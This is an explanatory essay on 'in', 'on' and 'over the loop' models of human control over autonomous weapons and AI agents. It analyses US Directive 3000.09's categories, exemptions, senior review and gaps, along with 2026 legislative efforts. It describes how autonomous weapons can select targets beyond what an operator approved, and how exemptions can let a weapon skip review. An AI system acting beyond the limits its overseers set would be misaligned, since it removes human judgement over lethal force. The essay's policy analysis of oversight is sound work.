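# Humans in, on and over the loop: competing models of human control over weapons and AI agents

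## What "in", "on" and "over the loop" mean

Engineers, armed forces and regulators often describe human control over an autonomous system by where a person stands in relation to a "loop". A person in the loop approves each action before the system can carry it out. A person on the loop watches while the system acts by itself, and can stop or override it. A person over the loop sets goals, limits and rules in advance and reviews the results in aggregate, without watching individual actions. The terms come from control engineering and spread through military writing about drones and missile defences. Regulators and companies now also use them for civilian software, including AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking many steps themselves, using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or a payment account.

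"In the loop" and "on the loop" have fairly settled definitions, but "over the loop" has at least two. None of these phrases means much until the speaker specifies which loop. The same common air-to-air missile can count as having a human in the loop or not, depending on which loop is meant.

### The loop and the kill chain

A loop is a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that a machine or an organisation repeats. A thermostat, for example, measures the room temperature, compares it with its setting, turns the boiler on or off, and measures the temperature again. The last step closes the loop because the result of each action feeds into the next decision.

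Armed forces follow a longer version of this cycle, called the kill chain, when they attack. A person or machine must find a possible target, identify it, track it, select it for attack, engage it (use a weapon against it) and assess the damage. If the target survives, the cycle starts again.

Machines can take over these steps one at a time. A radar might find and track aircraft while people do the rest. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, does far more. The US Navy, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), says it does its own searching, detecting, evaluating, tracking, engaging and kill assessment, which is nearly the whole chain. When officials promise "a human in the loop", they almost always mean that a person will select the target or fire, not just assess the damage afterwards.

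### The standard definitions for weapons

Human Rights Watch wrote *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its definitions have lasted: DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, still used them as the standard ones fourteen years later. They sort robotic weapons by what the human does:

- An in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command.
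- An on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- An out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

An article published in The Conversation in early 2016 illustrates different levels of human control with familiar weapons. The Patriot anti-missile system can pick a target by itself but will not fire until a person presses a button to confirm, so the person is in the loop. Once someone has activated the Phalanx, it can show its operator an abort button and fire unless the operator presses it, so the operator is on the loop. A mine detonates without human confirmation, and nobody can stop it.

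The labels describe how people operate a machine more than the machine itself. Human Rights Watch described South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry gun for the border with the North, as needing a human command to fire at the time. But an engineering journal had reported that the gun also had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision to fire. If so, someone could take the human out of the loop by changing a setting.

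Human Rights Watch uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" for out-of-the-loop weapons and also for on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that they are "effectively out-of-the-loop". Its example is the C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. It quotes the military writer Peter Singer, who observed that the C-RAM's operator has only a veto and about half a second to use it. The operator is nominally on the loop, but Human Rights Watch considers a veto meaningless if nobody can realistically use it.

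This seems right, but it makes the definitions harder to apply. They originally depended on the human's position in the loop, which anyone can check by looking at the control panel. Once weak supervision counts as none, the classification depends on how good the supervision is, and Human Rights Watch gave no threshold for that, so two honest observers could classify the same gun differently. The organisation also applied the rule only to weapons with a human on the loop. Israel's Iron Dome sends its operator a recommended response within a split second of detecting a rocket, and the operator must decide almost at once whether to fire. Formally, that operator is in the loop, but it is hard to see why a rushed approval should be trusted more than a rushed veto.

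US military policy sorts weapons under names of its own, for which Human Rights Watch (2013) worked out the nearest loop equivalents.

### Where the terms came from

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than armed drones. DiNapoli traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into only two kinds, those with a human in the loop and those without. A pilot with a hand on the stick, for example, is in the loop.

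Undersea work soon made that division hard to maintain. Murky water and signal delays made remote arms awkward to steer by hand, and no computer of the 1970s could do the whole job alone. Engineers compromised on what they called supervisory control, in which the machine makes its own decisions over short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally takes the controls or reprograms it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how operators and computers could divide such work, and became famous for its scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1, the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it chooses an action and informs the person in plenty of time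 to stop it. At level 10, it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a shorter scale for weapons, adapted from one by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The two scales line up with the loop terms roughly like this:

| Position of the person | Sheridan and Verplank: ten levels | Amoroso and Tamburrini: five levels for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | 1–5: the person decides, with growing help, or approves the computer's choice | 1–3: the person selects the target, chooses from a program's suggestions, or approves the program's choice |
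| On the loop | 6: the computer acts unless the person stops it in time | 4: the program selects and engages; a supervisor can override it and abort |
| Over or out of the loop | 7–10: the computer acts, then reports afterwards or not at all | 5: the program attacks on the basis of mission goals that people fixed at planning or activation |

The scales make two weaknesses of the loop vocabulary easier to see. First, "in the loop" covers very different jobs. An officer who studies several possible targets and picks one is in the loop, and so is an officer who clicks "approve" on the only target a program proposes. The second officer leaves much more of the thinking to the machine. Second, both scales rank only what happens between person and machine around the moment of action, so the bottom row doesn't distinguish a system that runs under carefully written and regularly revised human rules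 from one that nobody governs.

"On the loop" entered US Air Force planning around 2009. Human Rights Watch quotes the service's forecast that people would increasingly be on the loop, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions", instead of in it. The Air Force also predicted that advances in AI would let systems make combat decisions and act within legal and policy constraints without necessarily needing human input. This describes control through rules set in advance, though the Air Force didn't give it a "loop" name.

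Later Air Force usage was looser. *Keeping the Human Involved*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Colonel Brandon Baker, the service's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, wanted to take people out of the loop and put them on it. Baker meant that one pilot should oversee a fleet of small drones instead of flying a single aircraft. A human would still decide on airstrikes. The two statements are consistent only because they concern different loops, with the same pilot on the loop for flying and, presumably, in the loop for airstrikes.

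### Two meanings of "over the loop"

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) publishes voluntary guidance for organisations that use AI at scale. The second edition, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), describes three degrees of human oversight. With a human in the loop, the AI only makes recommendations, as when a doctor uses it to find possible diagnoses and then makes the final decision. With a human out of the loop, the AI has full control and nobody can override it, as in product recommendations and an airline's automatic scheduling. The middle degree is "human-over-the-loop (or human-on-the-loop)", in which a person monitors the system and can take over when something unexpected happens, or adjust its parameters while it runs. The example is a driver with satellite navigation who changes the route because of a traffic jam.

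PDPC therefore treats "over" and "on" as synonyms. This usage is coherent, and many readers will meet it first, but one of the framework's own examples fits it badly. Suade Labs, a firm whose software helps banks comply with financial regulation, keeps a human in the loop for interpreting the software's results, because mistakes there would seriously harm its clients. For tuning the model, it uses what PDPC calls a human-over-the-loop approach. Some clients would rather have false alarms than missed problems and others prefer the reverse, so people adjust the model to suit. They are deciding beforehand which kind of mistake the model should lean towards, rather than watching it work and intervening when necessary.

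That is close to the second meaning, in which a person over the loop governs by setting rules rather than controlling individual actions. A British training card for military AI projects, *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, uses a similar definition. The card, produced with Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, gives the person over the loop "strategic oversight" without granular control. It describes this role as closely related to being on the loop, but with less ability to intervene or less information on which to base an intervention.

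European guidance calls a similar idea "human-in-command". It is one of three approaches to oversight in the 2019 ethics guidelines by the European Commission's expert group on AI, alongside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. Under the group's definition, a human in command oversees a system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* describes this as shaping how people use and evaluate a system over time. Human-in-command is broader than the second sense of "over the loop", because it can also include the power to override a particular decision. In both, the person is responsible for the terms on which the system operates and does not judge each action it takes.

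From here on, "over the loop" has this second meaning, and "on the loop" means a supervisor who watches and can step in. This choice is partly for convenience, because using both terms for supervision would leave no term for control through rules.

In both "over the loop" and "out of the loop", the system acts with nobody watching. The terms are still worth distinguishing, because people over the loop can change the system's settings or switch it off while it runs. Suppose a bank's software blocks thousands of suspicious card payments a day. Staff choose the threshold for blocking and cap the sums the software may freeze. Each week they check how many honest customers it has stopped, and they change the threshold if the number is too high. They neither approve the blocks nor watch them happen, but they are over the loop because they set the software's limits and can change them. If they couldn't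 change the threshold or switch the software off while it ran, they would be out of the loop, however carefully they had chosen the original settings. Some people see no difference between the two terms. DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former secretary general of NATO, considers a human who only gives the initial order to be out of the loop.

Under that test, some of PDPC's own cases would be classified differently. Its framework recommends an out-of-the-loop approach for an online shop that suggests food to customers, because a bad suggestion does little harm. It also has the shop review the approach regularly as risks and social norms change. A shop that sets the purpose, reviews the results and can alter the arrangement is over the loop in the second sense. The same shop can therefore meet a requirement under one set of definitions and fail it under another, so anyone comparing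 policies from different countries has to check how each one defines its terms.

### Which loop? The case of a radar-guided missile

The AMRAAM is an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991, long before the debate over modern AI in weapons. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) describes how a pilot uses it. The pilot's radar picks up an aircraft as a "track", and the pilot establishes by various means that the track is hostile, then releases the missile. The missile flies by itself to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the track again, calculates the best path to intercept it, and destroys it.

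Whether the missile has a human in the loop depends on which process counts as the loop. If it is the decision to launch, a human is in the loop, because a person identified the target and chose to fire at it. If it is the missile's own search and interception, no human is in the loop, because no person gives approval when its radar settles on an object or when it then sets its course. The same is true of civilian machines. DiNapoli points out that a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping the right speed and distance from the vehicle in front.

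Always drawing the loop as widely as possible would make the phrase "human in the loop" useless, because every weapon would then have a human in the loop, including all the ones that critics want to ban. People always decide to use a weapon. In an interview for *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), the researcher Heather Roff cites what the UK defence ministry calls the empty hangar problem: nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that the autonomous aircraft has gone off to war on its own. Drawing the loop as narrowly as possible would make every guided weapon count as uncontrolled, since no human approves each movement of a missile's fins.

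A sensible place to draw the line is the choice of target, because that is the decision people are worried about. The AMRAAM is somewhat hard to classify even by this test. The pilot chooses a particular aircraft, but the missile has to find it again with its own radar. If a different aircraft has entered that airspace in the meantime, the missile could in principle home in on something the pilot never approved. Whether the missile then "selects" a target depends on what the word means, and Roff complains that the official US definition of an autonomous weapon leaves open whether "select" means anything more than "detect". Some writers, including one in War on the Rocks, conclude that the military should stop using loop language and refer to human judgement instead.

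A less drastic remedy is to specify which loop is meant. The article in The Conversation distinguishes the firing loop, in which a weapon selects and engages targets, repeatedly if necessary, from the earlier policy loop, in which someone sets the rules the weapon will follow. A human can be in, on or off either loop. For the AMRAAM, the policy loop includes whoever decided what counts as a hostile track and when a pilot may shoot at one. With the Patriot, programmers enter the targeting rules and an operator confirms each shot, so people are in both loops. With the Phalanx, people are in the policy loop and on the firing loop. The article's extreme case is Skynet, the fictional computer in the *Terminator* films, which has no human in either loop.

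The article would always require a human in the policy loop, where the rules are set, and would ban any weapon without one. It is less strict about the firing loop, where a machine can apply those rules. Fast-moving threats can require a human to be on that loop instead of in it, as with the Phalanx, and a few long-accepted weapons, such as naval mines, may have a human off it. Sir Roger Carr, the chairman of the arms maker BAE Systems, had drawn a similar line in a debate at Davos that January, when he objected to machines that would decide "who to fight, how to fight and where to fight".

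A person over the loop takes part in the policy loop but not the firing loop, and can return to the policy loop to change the rules after the weapon is deployed. The people who lay a naval mine also take part only in the policy loop, where people decide what will set the mine off and where to lay it. But nobody can change the rule in a mine that is already in the water, even if the trigger was chosen badly or a ferry route moves. The people who laid it are therefore out of the loop while it lies there.

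## What the US directive on autonomous weapons requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, later in the same post, approved its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive sorts weapons into categories, requires testing for all of them, and requires senior officials' approval for some. It doesn't ban any kind of weapon, contrary to a number of news reports, and the current text doesn't contain the phrase "human in the loop".

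The directive is an internal order, not a law. It binds the armed forces and the rest of the Department of Defense but not the CIA, which has played an active part in using armed drones. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. The main US policy on weapons that attack by themselves therefore does not cover naval mines. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to include software that only finds targets and recommends them to officers.

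### Three categories of weapon

The glossary of the 2023 text defines three categories, and the differences between them lie in what the operator does:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that its users intend to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
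- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop, and other autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop. These pairings are a fair guide, but they are inexact in places.

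A semi-autonomous weapon may fire without a person's approval for each shot. It may also find, track and identify possible targets, suggest them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen and time its own fire. The operator has to keep control only over the choice of targets, and one choice can cover a whole group of tanks, so the operator may be out of the loop once the targets are chosen.

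The directive has no category for humans over the loop. An unsupervised drone that a commander can recall or redirect in mid-flight falls in the same category as one that nobody can reach after launch.

The definitions also depend on both what a weapon can do and what people intend it to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as having an "operator on the loop". The drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, but in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on whether to attack, so a weapon that could be autonomous is apparently being used as a semi-autonomous one. For the purposes of review, the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if its users intend it to work autonomously in any mode.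 The South Korean sentry gun with a reported automatic mode would therefore count as autonomous if its owners meant to use that mode, even rarely.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central rule in both versions is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 glossary does not define the phrase.

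A US government white paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level of human judgement suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The research service adds that human judgement covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why people will use the weapon, and need not mean manual control.

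There is a good case for a flexible standard, because some decisions allow much less time for human judgement than others. A ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond, so most of the human judgement has to go into the decision to switch the gun on. Officers planning to bomb a building in a city may have days to study it. A fixed level of judgement for both cases would either leave the ship undefended or permit recklessness in the city. The political scientist Michael Horowitz defends the standard on similar grounds. Because the standard mentions commanders as well as operators, a commander's judgement before launch can count even where an operator contributes nothing afterwards. The standard therefore does not favour any particular human position, whether in, on or over the loop.

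Nobody can tell from the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" alone whether a given weapon fails the standard. In its 2023 review of the directive, Human Rights Watch complained that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who decides. The complaint about who decides is only partly fair, because three named officials have to verify that a weapon meets the standard when it goes to senior review. But they have no written measure of "appropriate" to apply, and most weapons never reach them.

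### Testing, controls and limits

The directive's technical requirements make the phrase somewhat more specific. They apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review.

The directive first requires the armed services to check a weapon's hardware and software and test it in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. They must also look for emergent, or unplanned, behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, the tests must show that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. After later changes, the services must test the weapon again to confirm that its critical safety features still work. The Congressional Research Service takes this to include changes that result from machine learning, so a drone that had learned to recognise a new kind of vehicle would need new tests.

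The Department of Defense's stated goal is to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements, such as attacks on the wrong target, to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The glossary adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", but it gives no acceptable error rate.

Trained operators must also be able to readily understand the interface, including which actions fall to them and which to the machine. The interface must show the system's status, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are modest, but supervision depends on them, because an operator cannot usefully supervise a gun without knowing whether it will hold fire until permitted or is about to fire.

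The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The 2012 version mentioned only time. Human Rights Watch welcomed the addition of geography and other operating conditions in the 2023 version.

This may be the directive's most important rule for a weapon without a supervisor, since these limits are most of the control the commander still has after launch. But the directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander who intends a drone to search a whole province for a week satisfies the rule as long as the drone stays in the province and stops after the week.

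### Who approves a weapon, and when

An autonomous weapon needs approval twice unless it is exempt. Before formal development, the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group from across the department supports these officials.

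At the development stage, reviewers check that the design allows people to exercise appropriate judgement, keeps to its limits of time and area, and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that there are plans for testing and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, the services must have demonstrated that the controls, training and doctrine allow people to exercise judgement in practice, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour. Lawyers must also have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or use that could make it fail.

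What these reviews cover depends on how the directive defines the two stages. Formal development usually begins after a preliminary design review, so engineers can explore an autonomous weapon and build early versions of it before any of the three officials has approved the idea. The definition of fielding is broad enough to include sending a prototype on real operations, so a service can't avoid the later review by calling the weapon experimental.

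An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. For example, a drone approved to attack radars in a desert would need new approval to attack trucks in a town.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause in the 2012 text did not extend to legal review. The 2023 clause drops this exception, although the armed services still have a separate duty to carry out legal reviews. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

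### What is exempt from senior review

Paragraph 1.2.d lists the weapons that skip the senior review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons, if they have no mode in which their users intend them to work autonomously;
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed installations, vehicles or ships locally against materiel targets, when the attack leaves little time or threatens to overwhelm the defence by numbers;
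3. operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets;
4. autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, such as some forms of electronic attack.

"Materiel" means equipment, not people. The 2012 version made the same distinction for local defence by letting supervised weapons select any target except humans.

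The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, and it is oddly broad. Crewed ships are exempt only for local defence against urgent or overwhelming attacks, but neither condition applies to uncrewed ships. The case for letting a machine fire quickly is surely weaker when there is nobody on board to protect.

The 2023 revision also removed a rule about lost communications. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets on their own if they lost contact. Under the current text, a drone designed to do so would have an autonomous mode and need senior review, so the practical difference may be small, but officials can now approve a design that the earlier rule prohibited.

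Weapons exempt from senior review still go through ordinary testing, legal review and procurement, and officials must record why each is exempt. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when a service or agency asks. The organisation that wants the weapon first judges which category it belongs in, and has some reason to prefer the one with less paperwork.

### Classifying a missile, a gun and a drone

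A pilot firing an AMRAAM air-to-air missile selects a particular aircraft, which suggests the missile is semi-autonomous, but its own radar might lock on to a different one. Under the directive's glossary, a missile that locks on after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if it relies on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in its seeker's view. The AMRAAM is therefore semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

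This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the category depend partly on how pilots behave. If pilots began firing the same missile into empty sky, hoping it would find something, nobody would have selected the target. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to use a weapon outside its exemption in this way.

The Phalanx, the gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It is autonomous because it can select and engage targets without further input after activation, and operator-supervised because its operator can halt it. It shoots at missiles, which are materiel, in the local defence of a crewed ship against attacks that leave very little time to respond. It therefore meets every condition for the local-defence exemption and needs no senior review. If the navy used it against people in small boats, the exemption would no longer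 apply.

Suppose an officer launches a drone into a valley to destroy any enemy tank of a certain model, and nobody watches it afterwards. The officer has chosen a type of tank, which under the glossary is not a specific target group, so the drone selects its own targets and is autonomous. No exemption applies, because the drone is unsupervised, is attacking rather than defending, and uses lethal force. It therefore needs both senior approvals. Adding a supervisor would put a person on the loop, but the drone would still need review because it would still be attacking.

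Weapons of roughly this kind already exist outside the United States. Israel's Harpy, which has targeted radar emitters since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous and that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

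### The tank formation that scatters

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends heavily on what counts as a "specific target group". The glossary's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. Just Security tests the definition with a case in which aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks and, twenty minutes later, a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. The swarm looks semi-autonomous at launch because a person has selected a particular formation. But the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive, which raises the question of whether the swarm may find and attack them individually.

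Arguably, the swarm may still attack the tanks after they drive apart, because they are the same tanks the operator selected. Under the glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon can acquire, track and identify targets itself. The glossary also allows some doubt about whether a homing missile will find the right aircraft, and the same allowance might cover a swarm that arrives quickly and searches a small area. It would also be strange if the enemy could remove the brigade's permission to attack by splitting up its tanks.

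The argument against classifying the swarm as semi-autonomous is that the glossary requires a "discrete group", and tanks spread among woods and villages may no longer be one. The swarm has to distinguish tanks in the original formation from any others it meets. If it can recognise only the model, it will attack every tank of that model in the area, including tanks from other units that no operator considered. That is an attack on a type of target, which the glossary expressly rules out for semi-autonomous weapons.

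Under the directive's wording, the answer should depend on whether the drones can tell the original tanks from others. If reconnaissance aircraft followed each tank as it left the formation, the operator's selection still identifies those tanks. If the swarm has only a model and a search area, it is selecting targets itself. A smaller search area makes mistakes less likely but does not change who selects the targets. But the Pentagon has not specified how narrowly a target group must be defined, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that the swarm is comparable to homing missiles.

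The rule on time and area helps a little. If the swarm can no longer complete the attack within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or get input from an operator. But the tanks may still be inside the permitted area, in which case the rule isn't triggered. And the swarm can't contact an operator if the enemy is jamming the radio.

The three senior officials must approve the swarm twice if hunting scattered tanks counts as autonomous, but do not have to review it at all if it counts as semi-autonomous. The developers have to decide which it is before anyone knows how the tanks will behave. Just Security also doubts that the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible for the swarm's mistakes, and wants the Pentagon to cover such cases in the definition.

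### Human Rights Watch's objections and the Pentagon's answers

Human Rights Watch had criticised the 2012 directive and found the 2023 version much the same. Five days after the new text took effect, an unnamed Pentagon official briefed campaigners on it, and Human Rights Watch reported several of the official's answers. Some of the objections are much stronger than others.

The weakest argument is that the new text replaces "shall", which signals an obligation, with "will". The official replied that this was house style, and the Pentagon's style guide does tell writers not to use "shall".

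Another objection concerns the definition of an unintended engagement, the error the directive exists to prevent. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that were not the intended targets, while the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worried that a weapon could now wreck civilian infrastructure without this counting as a failure, as long as it had aimed at something else. The official answered that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The worry seems overstated, because the new definition also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

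The near-complete removal of the word "control" is more revealing. The 2012 text referred to preventing "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 text dropped this and several similar phrases. The official explained that "control" had raised questions about how it differs from "judgment", and that it was "cleaner" to focus on judgment. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires "operator control" over target selection. Most countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons put their demands in terms of control, and the United States had repeatedly objected to the word in international talks. The edit keeps American policy separate from the standard those countries want.

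Human Rights Watch also noticed that testing no longer has to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, only provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording is arguably more honest, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, but it gives critics a weaker standard to hold the Pentagon to.

The strongest objection concerns secrecy. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, which was then more than six years old. At the 2023 briefing the official would not comment on individual weapons. Outsiders could not tell whether the reviews were strict, lax or unused. Congress has since required a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but it goes to the defence committees, not the public. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise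 autonomous weapons policy* (June 2026) still described the department as disclosing little about how it applies the directive.

The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The finding concerns the AI guidelines, not the senior review, but it is a reason to doubt that written requirements alone ensure compliance.

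Finally, Human Rights Watch objects that the directive prohibits nothing, which the Pentagon doesn't dispute. The group wants bans on weapons that select targets without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon that targets people may go ahead with senior approval or a waiver.

### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The signing came a few months after a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons.

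The memorandum gives little idea of what the update should change. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean a lighter senior review. It also calls for AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. This brings back the word "control", which the 2023 revision had tried to avoid, but the definition does not require anyone to approve actions in advance.

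The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of 5 December 2026, there was no public sign of a revised directive, and the 2023 text appears to still be in force. The secretary of defense must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, but this requirement doesn't oblige the department to announce the change.

Congress has been trying to write parts of the directive into law. On 4 June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill on human judgement in autonomous weapons. He also added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill by 18 votes to 9 on 11 June.

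The committee's text would require commanders to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also forbid using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This ban would achieve little on its own, because it turns the directive's vaguest phrase into a legal test, but the bill also includes requirements meant to make the phrase more specific. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a weapon would have to let human operators supervise it, include ways to intervene or stop it, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of how it selected its targets.

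This would be a bigger change than the familiar wording suggests, because the directive lets officials approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises after launch. If the Senate's list means that a supervisor must be able to intervene throughout an attack, every autonomous weapon would need a human on the loop, and a drone designed to hunt where the enemy jams all radio links could hardly comply. If it means only that the weapon needs a stop function that works when the radio link is working, much less would change.

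The House of Representatives' version would require the Pentagon to issue or revise guidelines for AI that supports or influences decisions about force, including software that recommends targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such software can influence an attack without changing the weapon's classification as semi-autonomous.

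None of this seems to be law yet. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its version by mid-October, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee. No report of a final bill had appeared by 5 December, and it is unclear whether the human-judgement provisions will survive negotiations between the chambers.

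The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. An internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The published plans don't mention the senior review, but the command could affect how weapons reach that review. The Senate committee's bill would give the command "some test and evaluation authorities", a staff member told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2026, *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*). The command would then help to judge whether drones were ready while under pressure to build up drone forces quickly.

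The directive would need some amendment to cover the new command, which the 2023 text does not name. The duty to submit weapons for senior review currently falls on the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, while other combatant commands mainly use weapons developed elsewhere. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities". If it develops its own weapons, it should have the same duty to submit them.

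## The case for human approval of each action

Directive 3000.09 lets a weapon choose its own targets if senior officials agree. Many of its critics want a person to consider and approve each attack beforehand. They include human rights groups, roboticists, lawyers and some soldiers, and they don't all want the same rule.

Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, holds one of the strictest views. He wants a person to deliberate about every target, not just approve whatever a program proposes. The campaign group Article 36 is somewhat less strict. It has called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks" (Roff and Moyes, *Meaningful Human Control*, 2021), and one attack can include many shots. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let the required level of control vary with the weapon's task, where it operates and how it works. In *Hands on the Trigger*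 (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in lethal force by law.

Some military writers reject the focus on approval. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole process of an attack, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on.

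The case for approval rests mainly on the laws of war, human dignity and responsibility, and these support different rules.

### The laws of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, tells attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects (distinction). It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage (proportionality). Attackers must also do what they feasibly can to check a target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful (precaution). The argument for approval is roughly this:

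1. An attack must satisfy all three rules in the circumstances in which it happens.
2. Whether it does so depends on context and on people's intentions, which machines cannot judge well enough.
3. So a person must judge each attack beforehand.

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) gives the example of a man firing a rifle. He may look hostile, but a quick look around might reveal that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. A program could correctly detect the rifle and still misclassify the man as hostile. Proportionality is arguably even harder to automate, because no sensor can measure military advantage. The value of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on what the commander plans to do next.

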